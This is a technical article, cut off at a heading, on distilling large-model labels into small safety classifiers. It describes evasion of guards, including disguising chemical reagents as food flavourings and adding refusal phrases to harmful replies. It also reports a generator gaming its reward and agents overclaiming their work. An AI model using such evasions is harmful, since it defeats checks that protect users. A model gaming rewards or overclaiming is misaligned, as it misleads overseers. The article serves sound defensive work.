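# Using a large teacher model to generate, label and filter synthetic training data for small safety classifiers

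## Why small safety classifiers are trained on a larger model's labels

A safety classifier is a model that checks whether a message sent to an AI system, or the system's reply, breaks a safety policy. The policy is a set of written rules defining which content is harmful and which is harmless. Practitioners also call the classifier a guard model or a guard. It runs separately from the assistant it protects, so a developer can correct or replace it without retraining the assistant. The classifier usually labels the text harmful or harmless, sometimes with the name of the violated rule, and the surrounding application then blocks, refuses or passes the text.

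Guards moderate both prompts and responses. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) defines prompt moderation as judging whether the user's request is unsafe, and response moderation as judging whether the reply is unsafe given that request. The two verdicts can differ. In an example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant gives an unsafe reply, suggesting they steal one from a zoo. A prompt guard runs before the assistant starts to write, and a response guard runs before the user sees the reply.

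A classifier that sees only a model's reply can miss harm that is clear only from the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, so that the reply looked innocent by itself. The researchers responded with a classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. This more than halved the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but made the safeguard 50% more expensive to run.

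### What each check costs

That cost matters because the guard checks every message, and nearly all of them are harmless. The closest public figure is from social media, where human annotators judged 2.7% of randomly drawn posts unsafe (*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 2026). Chat traffic will have a different rate, but an operator still pays mostly to check harmless messages.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the clearest figures on how much safety classifiers add to computation and refusals. Its first Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) used one classifier on prompts and another on responses to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They increased the computation needed to run the assistant by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic refused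 by 0.38 percentage points. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2026 version adds about 1% to computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

Most of the saving comes from not giving every message the same treatment. A cheap first classifier screens everything and hands only suspicious exchanges to a better one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost of such a cascade as

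C = C₁ + f · C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. In an intermediate version of the 2026 system the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting C₂ to 1 gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the second stage on everything. The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the assistant computes anyway while it writes.

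A probe needs access to the assistant's internals. A company that rents its assistant does not have this access, so it must run a separate model, whose size largely determines how long each check takes. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) timed fifteen guards in one benchmark run and found medians between 14 and 243 milliseconds per message. The fairest comparison is within one family, Qwen3Guard, where the model with 0.6 billion parameters took 37 milliseconds and the one with 8 billion took 153. On a set of English prompts, their F1 scores (a combined measure of how many harmful texts a guard catches and how many of its alarms are justified) were 0.85 and 0.86. On unaltered Russian requests, the small model did much worse, scoring 0.63 against 0.80. A small model can therefore nearly match a larger one on familiar material and still fall well behind it elsewhere.

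Output length also affects latency. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a latency of 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, an 8-billion-parameter guard that writes out its reasoning, and 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, a model of the same size that outputs about three tokens.

Without a graphics processor, guards of 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds per request. An encoder, a model that reads a text in a single pass and outputs scores instead of words, can be far smaller. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) measured a median latency of about 24 milliseconds for an encoder with 66 million parameters on a six-core desktop machine.

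### Why human labels are scarce

Before training, a small classifier can't apply the policy well enough to be useful. It has to learn which content violates the policy from labelled examples, often tens of thousands, and getting them from people is expensive.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 for anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. A crowdworker's label cost 8.3 cents and GPT-5.2's about a tenth of a cent. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) limited human labelling to 1,000 posts, about 1% of its collection of election-related posts, citing labour costs. Collecting harmful examples with human labellers costs more when those examples are rare. If 2.7% of posts are harmful, someone has to read about 37,000 random posts to find 1,000 harmful ones.

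Human-labelled data is difficult to obtain for reasons besides cost. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) lists several from work at the chip maker NVIDIA. The material is unpleasant enough that employers owe annotators some protection, licences and laws restrict what developers may share, and no two datasets use the same categories of harm. What counts as harmful also depends on the product. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the example of content that is appropriate for a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. When the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong, and a developer who relied on human annotators must hire them again.

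Human annotators also agree less than one might hope. For the 950 German comments that three annotators each labelled in the main round, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much lower in an earlier pilot that asked for the verdict in one question, so the researchers split it into one question about whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and another about whether it portrays these groups negatively.

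In the same study, classifiers trained on 24,774 comments labelled by GPT-5.2 did better on a human-labelled test than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, at roughly a tenth of the annotation cost. The advantage appeared only when the model answered the same two questions as the human annotators. The study covers one task in one language, and it can't separate the effect of the labels' source from the effect of their number. But a developer on a budget faces the same choice between fewer human labels and more model labels. Human labels were still needed to test the classifiers.

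### Distillation, and two kinds of label

Checking every live message with a large model costs far more than using it once to label a training set. At a tenth of a cent per verdict, a service with ten million messages a day would pay $10,000 a day, while labelling 100,000 training examples would cost about $100 in total. It therefore makes sense to use the large model, the teacher, to produce training data and a small model, the student, to check live traffic.

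Training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs is called distillation, the name Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The teacher can produce a hard label, which is a single class, or a soft label, which is a probability for each class. For the prompt "How do I open a padlock if I have lost the key?", the hard label might be "harmless" and the soft label might be 0.8 harmless and 0.2 harmful.

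The difference shows in training. Let p be the target probability of "harmful" and q the student's own estimate. The usual training objective is to minimise the cross-entropy

L = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

The loss is lowest at q = 0.2 with the soft label (p = 0.2), but with the hard label (p = 0) it keeps falling as q approaches 0. Training on the hard label therefore pushes the student towards a more confident prediction than the teacher's.

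Very confident teachers give soft labels that are hardly soft at all. Hinton and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Raw scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 at a temperature of T = 1, and 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 4. The student trains at the higher temperature and runs at T = 1 once deployed. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors with normal training and 74 when it was also trained to match a larger network's soft labels. The larger network made 67.

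A safety classifier with two classes is unlikely to gain that much. The digit network learned partly from the relations among wrong answers, such as which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. With only one wrong answer, a soft label adds only a degree of confidence. Some teachers return only the word "safe" or "unsafe", but a developer can still estimate their confidence by asking several times and counting the verdicts. For example, four verdicts of "safe" out of five give a confidence of roughly 0.8.

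### From Llama Guard to the present guards

Hinton and colleagues built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators, and tested their method on digits, speech and photographs. Language-model guards came later and at first relied on human labels. For Llama Guard, released in December 2023, Meta trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on data from a set of 13,997 prompts and responses labelled by its in-house experts. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues started from a policy instead, using a large model to write training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. That September, Alibaba's model team released Qwen3Guard, a multilingual guard for prompts and responses (Qwen, 2025). Training sets have also grown. *TRACE* (2026) lists 86,759 examples for WildGuard in 2024 and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard in 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open imitation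 of Anthropic's method released in July 2026, has versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters and a corpus of 1.26 million records. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports 54.1 million samples for Mistral's 3-billion-parameter guard of the same name, released in August, though that count includes the same text many times with different questions attached. Shieldstral takes its policy as a plain-language question at the time of use, as does the 4-billion-parameter guard in *AdaGuard* (2026), from October. Such guards make it easier for operators to change policies, but their developers still need labelled examples, now for many policies instead of one.

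### The pipeline

The method has seven steps.

1. Policy. The developer writes down which content is harmful and which is harmless.
2. Generation. The teacher writes examples meant to fall on one side or the other. The side it aimed for is the intended label, which nobody has yet checked.
3. Labelling. The teacher, or another large model in the role of judge, compares each example with the policy and assigns a class. It does so several times, or several models do so separately.
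4. Agreement score. The developer computes the share of judgments that give the same label. Four out of five is 0.8.
5. Threshold. The developer fixes the lowest agreement score at which an example stays in the training set, and removes the rest.
6. Training. The student learns from the examples that remain.
7. Test. The developer runs the student on a gold set, whose labels come from a source independent of the teacher and serve only for checking. One result to watch is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the student flags.

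Real projects vary this scheme. Shieldstral, for example, used an agreement filter with two judgments and a threshold of 1. It started with public datasets that already had labels, used a language model to judge each example again, and dropped the examples on which the two judgments disagreed.

### Coverage, purity and noise rate

Coverage is the share of generated examples that the filter in steps 4 and 5 keeps. Purity is the share of kept examples whose label is correct. The noise rate is the share of labels in a training set that are wrong, so after filtering it equals one minus purity.

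Suppose a teacher judges ten examples five times each, the majority judgment becomes the label, and the threshold is 0.8. The correct labels in the table come from careful human readers, and a developer would not normally have these labels.

| Example | Votes, harmful–harmless | Agreement score | Teacher's label | Correct label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 1.0 | harmful | harmful | yes |
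| 2 | 5–0 | 1.0 | harmful | harmful | yes |
| 3 | 0–5 | 1.0 | harmless | harmless | yes |
| 4 | 0–5 | 1.0 | harmless | harmless | yes |
| 5 | 4–1 | 0.8 | harmful | harmful | yes |
| 6 | 1–4 | 0.8 | harmless | harmless | yes |
| 7 | 5–0 | 1.0 | harmful | harmless | yes |
| 8 | 3–2 | 0.6 | harmful | harmful | no |
| 9 | 2–3 | 0.6 | harmless | harmless | no |
| 10 | 2–3 | 0.6 | harmless | harmful | no |

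Before filtering, two of the ten labels are wrong (examples 7 and 10), a noise rate of 20%. The filter keeps seven examples, so coverage is 70%. Six of those seven have the correct label, so purity is 86% and the noise rate falls to 14%. The filter removes one wrong label (example 10) and two correct ones. It keeps example 7 because all five judgments gave the same wrong label.

### A pool of 100,000 prompts

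The same arithmetic applies to a pool of realistic size. Suppose a teacher writes 100,000 synthetic prompts in two classes, harmful and harmless, and labels 85% of them correctly. The 85% is an assumption, but a plausible one, because a domain expert who relabelled 120 of the German comments without seeing the crowd's answers matched the crowd on 88.3%. At the prices Hakimi and colleagues paid, one machine label per prompt costs about $100 and five cost about $500, while one human label per prompt costs $8,300. The teacher that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used labelled 3.4 prompts a second on a modest graphics card, so labelling every prompt five times would take only about 41 hours.

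Without a filter, coverage is 100%, purity is 85%, and the student trains on 85,000 correct labels and 15,000 wrong ones. To reach 95% purity without discarding any correct labels, the filter must remove at least 10,527 of the wrong ones, leaving at most 4,473. The more correct labels it discards, the fewer wrong ones can remain.

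## Generating examples from a written policy

Some of the 15,000 wrong labels in that pool arise when the teacher writes the examples. For instance, it may be asked for a harmful prompt but produce a harmless one. Others arise later, when the teacher mislabels an existing prompt. Which error is more common depends on how the developer organises the writing, and the student learns different things from each.

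### Rules for both sides

A model asked for thousands of requests that break a broad rule, such as "no help with weapons", will mostly return variations on a few obvious ones. Developers therefore divide the policy into categories and generate examples for each one. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists nine categories, including violence, personal information and copyright violation. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents that run code and use tools, divides its policy into 7 domains, 28 risks and 185 variants.

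*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) subdivides a single rule by having a model list the dimensions of a case that can affect the verdict, then many possible values for each. For every new example, a program picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, and the generator writes a difficult case to match. Student models were more accurate when their training examples covered more of these values, though the gains shrank as the list grew.

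The policy also needs rules for harmless content. Sharma and colleagues call their list of rules a constitution. For a classifier that detects chemical-weapons content, the harmful rules cover acquiring, producing and weaponising restricted chemicals. The harmless rules cover ordinary chemistry, such as cooking and cleaning products; harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID; and everyday requests, such as gardening advice. The fake ID request counts as harmless here because the researchers wanted this classifier to detect only chemical-weapons content.

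The researchers trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless rules. Both versions also trained on the same fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Adding the examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help catch attacks because the researchers set the classifier's flagging threshold to keep false positives under a limit. A classifier that gives ordinary chemistry low scores can use a lower threshold, and so catches more of the harmful requests. Leaving out any one of the three groups made the classifiers worse.

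### Drafting prompts and responses

Prompt writing often starts from a few human-written examples. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Apple in which experts write seed queries, including borderline ones, for each category. A language model expands each category into related concepts, puts the concepts into realistic query templates, and then changes the style and tone. The researchers produced a million queries this way, half safe and half unsafe. Of the million, 200,000 were paraphrases of existing queries.

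The Qwen team also started from seed prompts, and added a list of keywords for each category. The generator has to include one given keyword in each prompt. The list for explosives contains the names of several explosives, so the prompts can't all be about the same one.

Models with safety training often refuse to write harmful prompts or replies, so developers use other models for that part of the data. Even a model that complies can produce unsuitable examples. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a model asked only for "unsafe" examples relies on what it learned in training about what is unsafe, which may differ from the developer's policy. Many of its examples are also benign, and a student that learns to treat those as harmful will flag too much harmless content.

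Response classifiers need example replies as well as prompts. In the Constitutional Classifiers pipeline, a model without the usual safety training writes prompts that span the rules, then writes both harmful and harmless replies to each prompt. Even this model occasionally refuses. A refusal is harmless, but it gets labeled "harmful" if the model was supposed to write a harmful reply. Sharma and colleagues therefore use another language model to find and remove accidental refusals among the prompts and replies. They call this step crucial, along with removing off-topic replies, but say they haven't tested all their practical advice in controlled experiments.

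The Qwen team collected replies from several kinds of model and from people. The team also included the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, because a guard model may have to check that text too.

### Varying wording, language and format

A developer can turn each generated example into many variants. Sharma and colleagues translate and paraphrase their examples, change the system prompt, and rewrite prompts in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes. Classifiers trained with more kinds of changes were generally more robust. The Qwen team translated its data into 15 additional languages, helping bring the total to 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English.

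Every variant inherits the label of its original, so a rewrite that changes the meaning produces a wrong label. In one of their paraphrasing prompts, Ilin and colleagues told the model to preserve the meaning but also to replace some words with offensive words that sound the same, which could turn a safe query into an unsafe one. The Qwen team checked its translations with automatic tests for mixed languages, a language-model judge and manual review of a random sample.

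### Label first or text first

A synthetic example can get its label before or after its text is written. In label-first generation, the developer chooses a label and the teacher writes a text to fit it. In text-first generation, the teacher or another model writes the text, and a model then labels it.

Suppose the policy contains these two rules:

- Harmful: asking for help to get into another person's account without their permission.
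- Harmless: asking how to use an account with its owner's permission, recover one's own account, or protect an account.

A label-first generator might produce the following drafts.

| Draft | Intended label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| My sister is away and doesn't know I'm asking. How do I get into her email? | harmful | harmful |
| My sister is away and gave me her password. How do I get into her email? | harmless | harmless |
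| How do people break into email accounts, and how can I keep them out of mine? | harmful | harmless |

The first two drafts are a matched pair with the same length, opening and question. They differ only in whether the sister has given permission, which is what the rule is about. The third draft does not match its intended label of harmful. It uses the vocabulary of a break-in, but the user is asking how to protect an account, which the policy permits.

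If the developer keeps the intended label, the student learns to flag people who ask for security advice. Having the teacher label the text afterwards would probably correct this mistake if the teacher applies the rule, but a teacher that reacts to the words "break into" would still label the prompt harmful.

Label-first errors are often lopsided. Suppose the teacher aims 50,000 of the 100,000 prompts at each class, but 12,000 of the intended harmful prompts turn out harmless and 3,000 of the intended harmless ones turn out harmful. The labels are 85% correct overall, but 12,000 of the 59,000 harmless prompts (47,000 + 12,000), about 20%, are labeled "harmful". A student that reproduced these labels would flag a fifth of similar harmless prompts, which is far too many for a deployed guard.

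A model can also generate supposedly benign examples that are too close to what the policy defines as harmful. Sharma and colleagues found some in their data from automated red-teaming, in which a model invents new attacks. They left all of that data out of the training set for one of their classifiers because these examples made the set noisier.

A badly chosen reward can teach a generator to write examples that don't match their intended labels. Ilin and colleagues rewarded their generator for examples that the classifier got wrong. It learned to write unsafe text when instructed to write safe text, and the reverse, so the classifier was marked wrong even when it had classified the text correctly. After two rounds of this training, the student classifier's F1 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, was 0.47, compared with 0.57 when the generator had only ordinary fine-tuning.

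In text-first generation, a model labels each example after it is written, so label errors come from the labelling model rather than from text that fails to match an intended label. These errors tend to cluster, because a model that misunderstands one kind of request will mislabel most examples of that kind. The developer also has less control over the balance of the data, since the generator may write very few examples that the labeller labels harmful. The Qwen team labelled its unlabelled data this way, combining the votes of several models, and reached an F1 above 0.9 for safety on a human-labelled validation set.

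Many pipelines combine the two orders by writing each example to fit an intended label and then having a judge check the label. In Mazza and Levi's system, a student trained on unchecked drafts classified 58% of a human-labelled test set correctly, compared with 85% for one trained on checked drafts. The system also rewrites drafts that fail the check, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from filtering alone. In one case, the rule concerned customers who repeat the same message three times, and the generator was supposed to write a conversation without such repetition. It wrote three questions about a bet, which one judge considered rephrasings of a single question. The generator then replaced one with a question about something else.

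### What synthetic prompts added in HarmAug

*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest measurement of text-first generation for a small guard. A language model with 2 billion parameters wrote 100,000 prompts intended to be harmful. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful reply to each prompt, and the researchers also kept a copy of each prompt with no reply so the student could learn to judge prompts alone. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, then labelled all three versions. The student, an encoder with 435 million parameters, trained on these examples and WildGuardMix, an existing labelled dataset.

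The synthetic data raised the student's average F1 across four test sets only slightly, from 0.727 to 0.736. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) rose more. AUPRC measures how well a model ranks harmful texts above harmless ones across all thresholds.

| AUPRC on each test set | Student without synthetic data | Student with synthetic data | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
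| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 | 0.482 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.813 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.836 | 0.772 |

Nearly all the gain is on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, the two sets that contain only prompts. The score fell slightly on the test portion of WildGuardMix, which resembles the student's other training data. This fits the method's purpose, which was to add kinds of prompts that the original dataset lacked. The number of groups of similar prompts rose from 65 to 332.

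The synthetic data doesn't fully explain why the student's average is higher than its teacher's, because the student was already ahead without it. The student also had labels from WildGuardMix, which did not come from this teacher. The teacher's weak score on ToxicChat suggests that many of its labels for chat-like prompts would be wrong, so a student trained only on the teacher's labels might have done considerably worse.

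Lee and colleagues also tried adding data by swapping, inserting and deleting words in the existing examples, which takes much less compute. This raised the average AUPRC to 0.816, a gain about half as large as HarmAug's, but lowered F1. Five larger generators, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, gave averages from 0.812 to 0.822, all below the result with the 2-billion-parameter model. Adding more synthetic prompts improved results up to the full 100,000, but with diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute partly to repetition. Hard labels worked better than any of the soft labels they tried.

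### Matched pairs

HarmAug's prompts were all meant to be harmful. The Qwen team also generated pairs of similarly worded safe and unsafe prompts, such as "How to make a cake" and "How to make a bomb". Training on both makes the student less likely to learn "how to make" as a sign of harm.

That pair still contains another clue, because the word "bomb" appears only in the unsafe example. Prompts written around a list of dangerous keywords will strengthen the link between those words and the unsafe label. A student model could do well on such data by detecting the keywords, and then wrongly flag a question about how a bomb squad works. A closer pair would use the dangerous word in both examples and change the request, just as the two emails above both involve the sister and the account but differ in permission.

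Other developers build their pairs differently:

- In *Shieldstral*, a language model rewrites a safe text so that it breaks one category of the policy. The rewritten text then appears twice in the training data, once with a question about that category and the answer "yes", and once with a question about a neighbouring category and the answer "no". Since the text is identical in both, its style can't give the answer away.
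- *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) keeps the prompt and changes the policy. A teacher writes new rules that either preserve or reverse the original verdict, and another model checks that the new answer follows from them. This suits guards that read the policy at the time of use.

Direct evidence that pairs of similar safe and unsafe examples help a small safety classifier comes from images. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes editing unsafe images to make them safe while changing little else. When training examples were scarce, adding the edited images to the training data helped simple image classifiers generalise to new images. The same seems likely to hold for text.

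### Shortcuts in synthetic text

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the policy. Synthetic data is especially prone to shortcuts because the generation process can tie a feature to a label. If most harmless replies are one-sentence refusals and most harmful replies are long sets of instructions, a student can score well by measuring length.

When different models write the safe and unsafe examples, a classifier can use tone as a shortcut for telling them apart. Ilin and colleagues used models with safety restrictions to write safe queries and models without them to write unsafe queries, so any difference in the models' writing habits also separates the labels. Similar problems occur when developers combine existing datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, found that a simple classifier using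 a language model's internal features could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Datasets with only one class contributed most of the shortcuts. A sensible precaution is to have each generator write both harmful and harmless examples, as the Constitutional Classifiers pipeline does for replies.

Stock phrases have caused measurable failures in real guards. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) examined the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and found that all 10,651 refusals were labeled "unharmful". That label is reasonable for a plain refusal, but a reply can also combine a refusal with harmful content, and the dataset has no such examples.

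The researchers then added stock refusal phrases to harmful replies, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. For WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard trained on this dataset, at least one of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.7% of cases. Three unrelated sentences did so in only 0.7%. The problem was generally worse in small guards, whose failure rates were 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average in the three model families where the researchers could compare sizes. A small student distilled from a large teacher may therefore rely on a shortcut that would have much less effect on a larger model.

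### Testing for shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts before training the student. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, describe a test for synthetic legal documents that would work equally well for safety data:

1. Reduce each example to surface features, such as its length and whether it contains certain phrases.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from these features alone.
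3. Shuffle the labels at random and repeat the procedure many times, to see how well such a classifier does by luck.
4. Compare the real result with the shuffled ones. If it is better, the surface features reveal something about the label.
5. Plant an obvious shortcut in the data and confirm that the test finds it.

The size of the effect matters as well as its statistical significance. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful example a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With 20,000 held-out examples, half from each class, the standard deviation of the AUROC due to chance is about 0.004. A result of 0.51 would therefore beat most shuffled runs, but a clue that weak is unlikely to do much harm. A result of 0.8 would be a good reason to generate the data again.

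Some surface features are legitimate evidence for a label. For example, a request that names a forbidden product is more likely to break a rule about that product. Antunes and colleagues allow such features for specific labels. They then check that, among examples sharing an allowed feature, the full text can predict the label but the other surface information can't.

A student model doesn't necessarily use a surface clue in its training data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.562 for a classifier that used five surface statistics to tell correct passages from decoys in synthetic question-answering data. A model trained on that data relied on the clue no more than a model trained on paraphrases without it. But both models answered only 28 to 30% of the original four-option questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. Because they had learned so little,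 the result is weak evidence that student models ignore such clues.

The more direct test is to change the suspected feature and see whether the trained student's output changes, as Feng and colleagues did with refusal phrases. This requires some idea of what to change. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search by having a language model read batches of unlabelled training texts and suggest surface patterns, each with short code to detect it. Editing the texts then shows which patterns affect the classifier.

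Developers can correct a known shortcut by adding examples where it gives the wrong answer. Another dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that go beyond plain refusals by explaining the possible harm, offering an alternative, or moving the conversation to a safer topic. In the same refusal-phrase test, two guards trained on data from Aegis2 failed in 5.6% and 4.9% of cases, close to their rates with unrelated sentences. These guards also differ from WildGuard in other ways, so the added replies may not account for the whole difference.

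## Labelling the examples and scoring agreement

A generated example has at best an intended label, which may be wrong. The teacher therefore judges the text against the policy one or more times, and the developer turns the results into an agreement score. Developers use four such scores. In the table, y is the intended label, v a fresh verdict, h the number of "harmful" verdicts, and p the probability that the teacher assigns to "harmful". Costs are for 100,000 examples at a tenth of a cent per judgment.

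| Score | Formula | Cost | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the intended label | 1 if v = y, otherwise 0 | $100 | The generator wrote something other than what the developer asked for |
| Vote share over k repeats by one teacher | max(h, k − h) / k | $500 for k = 5 | The teacher's verdict depends on chance |
| Vote share over a panel of m models | max(h, m − h) / m | One judgment from each model | The models read the text or the policy differently |
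| The teacher's confidence | max(p, 1 − p) | Nothing beyond the labelling itself | The text lies close to the teacher's own dividing line |

The same example can score low on one measure and high on another. The generator in the last section wrote "How do people break into email accounts, and how can I keep them out of mine?" as a harmful prompt, although the policy permits it. If a teacher labels it harmless five times out of five, its match with the intended label is 0 and its vote share is 1. Filtering on the match would discard a useful harmless example, while filtering on the vote share would keep it with a corrected label.

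### Checking the intended label

In *JurEE Not Judges*, Nasrabadi (2024) trained a group of small encoders to screen messages to a bank's chatbot. A language model predicted the label of each generated example, and Nasrabadi kept only the examples whose predicted label matched the intended one. The training set had about 41,000 real and synthetic messages in six classes. The encoders reached an F1 of 0.92 on held-out messages, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4o given the same six classes. It's unclear how much the label check contributed, because Nasrabadi also compared the synthetic messages with real ones, looked for outliers, and aimed to have people look at almost every example.

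Suppose the intended label and the fresh verdict are each right 85% of the time, and an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely. With two classes, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745.

The check keeps 74.5% of the examples, and 0.7225 / 0.745 = 97.0% of those have the correct label. More classes would raise this share, because two wrong labels could then differ. In a six-class policy with errors spread evenly over the five wrong classes, 99.4% of the kept examples would have the correct label. Real errors cluster in neighbouring classes, so the gain would be smaller.

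The same check works on labels from existing datasets. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard for text, images and audio, trained largely on public data. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out its reasoning and proposed a label for each text and image. Its labels differed from 20.9% of the 48,218 original text labels and 20.3% of the 17,004 image labels. Gemini cleared 9,738 texts that the datasets had marked as violations, and marked only 341 new ones.

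According to the team, the count is lopsided because many original labels were based on keywords, without regard to context. That is plausible, but a teacher more lenient than the policy would produce the same imbalance. The team checked samples of the changes by hand. For images, it kept every original violation label, including those on the 2,104 cases that the teacher had labelled as non-violating.

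### Repeating the judgment

Labelling an example several times can show how close the teacher's decision was, which a single label can't, but only if the sampling temperature is high enough for the answers to vary. Suppose the teacher's raw score for "harmful" is 0.4 higher than its score for "harmless". It answers "harmful" about 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98% of the time at 0.1. At 0, it always answers "harmful", so five repeats give an agreement score of 1 even though the decision was close.

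Real systems aren't perfectly repeatable even at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models compare chatbot answers, repeating each comparison ten times. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 4.9% on one benchmark, and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. These figures imply that roughly seven in eight items got the same verdict all ten times. Ayyagari suspects that the servers cause the flips, because rounding can depend on which other requests are being processed at the same time. Rounding differences affect close calls most, but repeating judgements at temperature zero is a poor way to find those close calls.

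Repeated verdicts are less consistent at a higher temperature. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of good answers. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% and 13.9% of verdicts went against the model's own majority (the flip rate), compared with 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. Flip rates varied widely between questions. Half the questions had rates of no more than 4% and 6%, while 28% had rates above 20%. This variation makes it possible to filter out the least consistent items. But a majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the result of 50 repeats with 95% probability, so five votes give only a rough measure of the hardest items. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers, so ordinary safety examples should need fewer repeats.

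Strong judges vary less from one repeat to the next. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had overstated how much of a task they had covered. It judged each of 774 runs eight times and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. With a teacher this consistent, a developer has to repeat the labelling many times to find a few doubtful examples.

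### Varying the wording and the order of the options

Repeating an identical prompt can't show whether a verdict depends on how the prompt is written. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested Qwen 3 8B on a benchmark of answer comparisons and found that individual runs matched the model's majority verdict 99.5% of the time. But swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict on 18.9% of items.

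Safety judgments are also sensitive to how the judge prompt is written. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and gave them all to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the prompt. Even among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role for the judge, the share differed by up to 20.1 percentage points. The effect varied by subject, from no change in harassment verdicts to a shift of up to 39.6 points in copyright verdicts. The experiment had no human labels, so it can't show which wording is best.

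*GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared prompt wordings against expert labels on 150 examples for a guard that reads images, reasoning and answers. A 32-billion-parameter model matched the expert labels 62% of the time with Llama Guard's default prompt, and 90% of the time with a prompt written for the task, some worked examples and an instruction to analyse before deciding. A developer can therefore gain more by improving the labelling prompt than by collecting many votes with a bad one.

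The order of the options also matters. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked models to choose between (A) flagging a text and (B) leaving it alone, then tested two changes on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In one combination, rewording the policy changed whether the model's errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. Swapping the letters did so in four, all involving the same two models.

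It therefore makes sense to vary the prompt's wording and alternate the order of the options across the five judgments. This costs nearly the same, and the vote share will also fall when a verdict depends on the wording. Every version has to state the same policy, because differences in the rules would also change the votes.

### Reading the teacher's confidence

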